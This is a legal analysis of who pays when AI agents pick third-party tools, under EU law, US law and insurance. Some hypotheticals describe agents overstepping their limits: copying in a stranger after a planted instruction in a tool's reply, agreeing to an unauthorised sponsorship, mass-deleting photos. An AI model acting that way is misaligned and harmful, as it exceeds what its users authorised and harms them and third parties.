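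*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that converts a currency and mails a supplier almost certainly isn't high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants for an employer may be, and partway through the task it could find an unknown third party's tool to translate a Polish CV.

Article 25(4) would then require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party whose tools the system uses, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This wording fits a tool that an agent picks in seconds, but the lawmakers probably had slower choices in mind. The Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, describes parts that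 the provider itself incorporates, for purposes such as model training, testing or integration into software.

A provider could sign agreements beforehand and restrict the agent to those suppliers, or the host could accept standard terms automatically when it connects to a tool. The Act allows the EU's AI Office to publish voluntary model terms, and a host could reject any tool whose developer had not signed them. But even if signing is almost instant, the promised help may take weeks, and the provider might need to learn which languages the translation tool handles badly before the agent ranks anyone. Terms that offer a tool "as is" would not meet the requirement.

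The provider could also use only open-source tools, because Article 25(4) doesn't require a written agreement with third parties who publish tools under a free and open-source licence. This exemption sensibly spares volunteers a lot of paperwork, but it also means that the tools requiring the least paperwork from the provider are those whose makers owe it nothing. The provider would still have to examine each tool itself to meet its other duties. How the exemption applies to a remote server is less clear, because the licence lets the provider read the published code but doesn't show that the server runs it.

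An employer can also become a provider unintentionally if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary one so that it becomes high-risk. A manager could do this with a single instruction, by telling a general office assistant to rank job applicants. The original provider must then hand over documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exception gives host makers a reason to include such a restriction in their terms.

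None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by the Act's middle tier of fines, up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, and the delay gives it time to explain in them how the article applies to agents. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. An agent that adds tools as it works does not have clear boundaries or stable risks.

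### Liability without fault for software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It replaces rules from 1985, expressly treats software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that this date comes from a recent correction to the original text.

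If R went on sale in October 2026, the old rules still apply to it. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update made after the new rules take effect may bring an older product under them. Replacing R's two input fields with free text might count as substantial, because it changes what R does and creates a new hazard, but correcting a spelling mistake in R's description would hardly count.

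Member states must pass national laws implementing the Directive by 9 December 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary adopted its law in December 2025 and that the 27 states were at very different stages. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), on the German site ifun, says the new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. But *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found that Austria's parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline.

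In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't sue a private company under the Directive. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the victim may have a claim against the state for being late. Once countries have passed their laws, the differences between them should be small, because the Directive forbids stricter or looser rules except where it expressly allows them.

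### Who counts as the maker of a combination

A manufacturer is liable for a defective component from another company if the manufacturer connected it to the product, or authorised or consented to someone else doing so. Components include "related services", digital services that a product needs for one or more of its functions.

R is probably software in this sense whether it is downloaded or remote, because the Directive's preamble includes software that people use over a network. The Directive therefore covers remote tools more clearly than the Cyber Resilience Act does. But the preamble also states that information is not a product, so R's developer could argue that a wrong exchange rate is only information.

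Whether R falls within the host maker's control is less clear. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending a brand or failing to forbid it. The host maker could rely on this if the employee picked R from a directory. Its argument is weaker if the agent installed R without asking, because the host maker's own software made the connection.

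An injured person may be able to avoid that question. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it. A host exists to run other people's tools. If it lets an unreviewed tool change every file without asking, the host itself may be less safe than people are entitled to expect, whoever made the tool. This rule is closer to a legal duty about combinations than anything in the directories' published terms.

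| Party | When it has to pay | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Host maker | The host is defective, or a defective tool is a component within its control | It neither connected the tool nor consented |
| Tool developer | The tool is defective | The host's design caused the defect |
| Importer or EU representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | None specific to its role, but many online tools have no such party |
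| Distributor | It fails to name a liable party or its own supplier within a month of a request | It names one |
| Platform where consumers buy from traders | It fails to name one, and its presentation made consumers think it was the supplier or controlled the supplier | It showed clearly who the seller was |

The official MCP registry probably fits none of these rows, since it lists metadata and sells nothing. A commercial directory is closer to the last row, especially if it presents third-party tools as features of its own assistant.

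Free and open-source software that someone develops outside a commercial activity is exempt. This protects the volunteer developer, but a company that builds the tool into a commercial product is still liable for that product.

If several parties are liable for the same damage, the injured person can demand the full amount from any one of them. That party can then try to recover a share from the others. It cannot pay less on the grounds that a hacker also contributed to the harm, and no contract can limit what it owes the injured person. A large manufacturer can, however, agree not to seek a share from a small software supplier.

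### A consumer's deleted photographs

Suppose a consumer asks an AI agent to remove duplicate photographs from a laptop. The agent finds S, a free tool from a developer outside the EU who also sells a paid version. S compares only file names. Cameras reuse names such as IMG_0001, so S deletes 4,000 family photographs that were not duplicates. A data recovery company restores them for 1,200 euros.

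The Directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes and the resulting financial losses. Januschewsky notes that the old 500-euro deductible for property damage has gone, so smaller claims are possible. If the consumer had a free backup, there would probably be no loss to claim. S is within scope even though it costs nothing, because its developer supplies it as part of a business.

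The consumer normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the host maker to disclose evidence such as the log of tool calls, and it presumes a defect if the host maker doesn't. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the consumer may need to show only that a defect is likely. The host maker can then try to prove that there was no defect.

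S's developer should be liable, but few people would sue abroad for 1,200 euros. It is more practical to sue the host maker, arguing either that its agent connected S or that its host allowed thousands of deletions without asking. If the court agrees, the host maker owes the full 1,200 euros. If the consumer had approved the deletion, the court could reduce the award for the consumer's own fault. An approval request that read "Delete 4,000 photographs?" would support a larger reduction than one that read "Allow S to tidy your library?"

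Small changes to the example would alter the result. If S had copied the photographs to a stranger instead of deleting them, the Directive would not apply, because the data would still be intact, though data protection law might help. If S had deleted photographs that the owner also used for work, the Directive would not cover the loss. But if S had physically ruined a laptop that the owner used for both work and private life, the Directive would cover it, because it excludes property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes.

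The consumer would also get nothing under the Directive if the agent had sent money to a fraudster. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It reports that JPMorgan leaves an AI agent's losses with the customer.

### The firm's leaked contract

The firm can't claim under the Directive either, because only natural persons can, and because a leak neither destroys nor corrupts the leaked contract. Nor can the supplier if it is a company. The outcome therefore depends mainly on contracts.

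Suppose a rival learns the supplier's prices from the leak and wins a 60,000-euro order that would have gone to the supplier. The firm had promised the supplier confidentiality, so the supplier claims the 60,000 euros from the firm. The firm is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case concerned only about 800 Canadian dollars and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but they could easily adopt its reasoning.

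The firm can then try to recover the money from the host maker. If it pays 24,000 euros a year for the host and the contract limits liability to one year's fees, it will recover at most 24,000 euros and bear the other 36,000 itself. It may recover nothing if the contract also excludes lost profits and a court decides that this exclusion covers the supplier's lost order.

R's developer is probably at fault, but R's terms may include an "as is" disclaimer. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce such a disclaimer against a victim of deliberate harm, so the firm would have a good claim if the developer planted the hostile sentence. The firm would still have to find the person behind the account. If someone else planted the sentence in the source R uses for its rates, the disclaimer would be harder to overcome. The registry promises no payment, and the developer's indemnity to a directory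 protects only the directory's owner.

The supplier could try to sue the host maker or R's developer directly for negligence. But it has no contract with either, and many legal systems give little protection against purely financial loss without one.

The firm can do most to improve its position before anything goes wrong. It could negotiate a higher liability limit for breaches of confidentiality and make compensation it owes to outsiders recoverable under the contract. It should also secure the right to the host's logs. A large customer may get these terms, but a small one will usually have to accept the standard contract or choose another host.

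### US law and the rule on component parts

The United States leaves most of these questions to the states. Under a widely cited rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating a sound component into a product and the integration made the product defective. R's developer would therefore not be liable if R was sound and became dangerous only in combination with D and M, unless the developer had helped design the combination.

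Under the rule, whoever assembled a combination is usually responsible for it. With an agent, the host maker built the means of connecting tools, the firm set the permissions, and the model picked the tool. A court could treat either the host maker or the firm as the assembler.

Whether software is a product remains disputed. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in 2025. The parties later settled, so no jury decided those claims. US product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss, so the firm would again have to rely on its contracts.

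A negligence claim would depend on whether the firm took reasonable care. Giving an agent confidential documents and letting it add unreviewed tools looks careless now that researchers have published so many attacks. Blycha and colleagues point out that a harm can be foreseeable even if nobody could predict exactly how it would happen. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but argues that it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties.

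Yao would look in the log for the point where the agent went beyond the task its user had authorised. For example, one man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. He had authorised the outreach but not the sponsorship, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Choosing R was part of the task in the contract mail, but copying in a stranger departed from it. Yao compares such departures to an employee's private detour, for which an employer may not be liable, and would consider strict product liability for the agent's developer. This would shift responsibility from the firm towards the host maker. But Yao's categories mainly concern a user and an agent, so a court would still have to decide how much responsibility R's developer bears.

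Courts have also disagreed about whether online marketplaces are liable for products that other companies sell through them. In *Bolger v Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company had sold through its site. Amazon had stored and shipped the battery, taken the payment and controlled the dealings between buyer and seller. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a similar case in 2021 because Amazon had never owned the product. A plugin directory controls the listing and sometimes recommends the tool, but if the tool runs remotely, its developer delivers the service. The comparison with *Bolger* would be stronger if the directory also took payment.

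California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim merely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Utah has a narrower rule for consumer protection cases. Neither law specifies who must pay for the harm. Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm or that someone else was at fault, so the host maker could blame R's developer.

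In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in 2024 let a claim proceed on the theory that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. The vendor might therefore be liable as well as the employer that used its software. California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses OpenAI of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that the case covers the attack on Hugging Face. That case concerns agents that broke into other companies' systems, whereas the firm's agent accepted a bad tool. None of these cases involves harm from a stranger's tool that an agent chose for itself, so applying them to R requires some guesswork.

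### Who should pay

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would hold the agent's owner ultimately responsible. Burgess bases this on a "Downstream Principle" that a tool only offers a result, and whoever receives it decides whether to use it. The tool's provider would remain responsible for serious bugs. Holding the owner liable gives the injured party an obvious defendant, and an owner who has to pay for leaks has good reason to restrict the agent's permissions.

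But a user needs information to refuse a bad tool, and may not have it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that other companies may keep a risk confidential or be unaware of it, or the risk may arise only when their technologies interact. They would keep the user primarily responsible and extend duties to others according to their contribution, knowledge and control, though they are writing about regulation rather than compensation.

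Making the host maker pay first has an economic advantage. Suppose a host maker could build protection against leaks for 2 million euros, while its 10,000 business customers would each have to spend 1,000 euros to get the same protection on their own, or 10 million euros in total. If the host maker bears the losses, it has a reason to build the protection once and spread the cost through its prices.

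But the host maker doesn't know which documents are confidential. A firm that always recovered its losses would have less reason to identify them to the host maker or keep the agent away from them. Host makers might also exclude small tool developers to protect themselves, and some open-source hosts have no company behind them that could pay.

Sharing the loss according to how much control each party has avoids placing it all on one of them. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a causal graph that would help courts divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses control, foreseeability and benefit to allocate duties under the Act.

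For the 60,000-euro loss, a court might assign 40% to the firm, 40% to the host maker and 20% to R's developer. If the developer has disappeared and each party owes only its own share, the supplier loses the developer's 12,000 euros. If each party is liable for the whole loss, the supplier gets paid in full, and the firm and the host maker might each contribute another 6,000 euros. Establishing the percentages would also take experts and lawyers, who could easily cost more than the loss.

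Strict liability would spare the supplier from proving that anyone was careless. It would also discourage the firm from using an agent for tasks where the likely harm exceeds the benefit even after every reasonable precaution. Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability for deployers as an open question and warn that it would impede the use of agents unless companies had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. Without them, a small firm could fail because of one sentence in a tool's reply. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by capping liability or by requiring insurance, as they do for drivers.

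These proposals are easier to reconcile if the law first decides whom the victim can sue, and then how the companies share the cost. For business losses, it seems reasonable to let the supplier claim from the firm without proving fault, and let the firm recover from the host maker and R's developer according to how much control each had. Lawmakers would also have to stop host makers from using contracts to reduce their share to almost nothing. For consumers, the host maker should pay first, because a person tidying photographs can't inspect a tool or negotiate a contract. The Directive comes close to this for the losses it covers.

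### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance can cover some of the losses the law leaves with the firm, but ordinary business policies vary in how they treat AI.

| Policy | How it might help | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury or physical damage to outsiders | Lost electronic data, and AI in some policies |
| Cyber | Investigating a leak, notifying people and defending claims | Leaks that involve no "unauthorised access" |
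| Professional or technology liability | Claims that a service, such as T's translation, was faulty | Promises that go beyond ordinary legal duties |
| Specialised AI cover | Losses when a tested system performs worse than expected | Systems or uses outside the tested setup |

The gap in cyber policies could affect cover for the contract mail, because the firm had authorised its agent to read the contract and send mail, and an insurer might argue that nobody broke in. The firm should ask for policy wording that expressly covers an authorised agent that follows a planted instruction.

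Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion of almost any use of AI for certain management and professional liability policies. A policy without such wording may still pay, but the insured firm would have to rely on terms not written for AI agents.

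Other insurers offer cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, which assesses AI systems, launched a policy with Lloyd's underwriters that covers certain claims when an AI system performs below expectations. AIUC combines insurance with its certificates for agents. Such cover depends on a test of how the system normally performs, so it suits a fixed set of tools better than an agent that adds R halfway through a task.

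Insurers worry most about many customers having the same loss at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing 50,000 euros. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing 5 million euros in total, and an annual premium of 500 euros per firm would cover them before expenses. But if all the firms use the same host and one flaw exposes them all, the claims could reach 500 million euros. The insurer would have to limit its total payout, charge much more or insure fewer customers of that host.

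A certifier's insurance normally pays only what the certifier legally owes, so it seldom covers losses above the liability limit in the certifier's contract. The firm would need its own policy to cover those losses.
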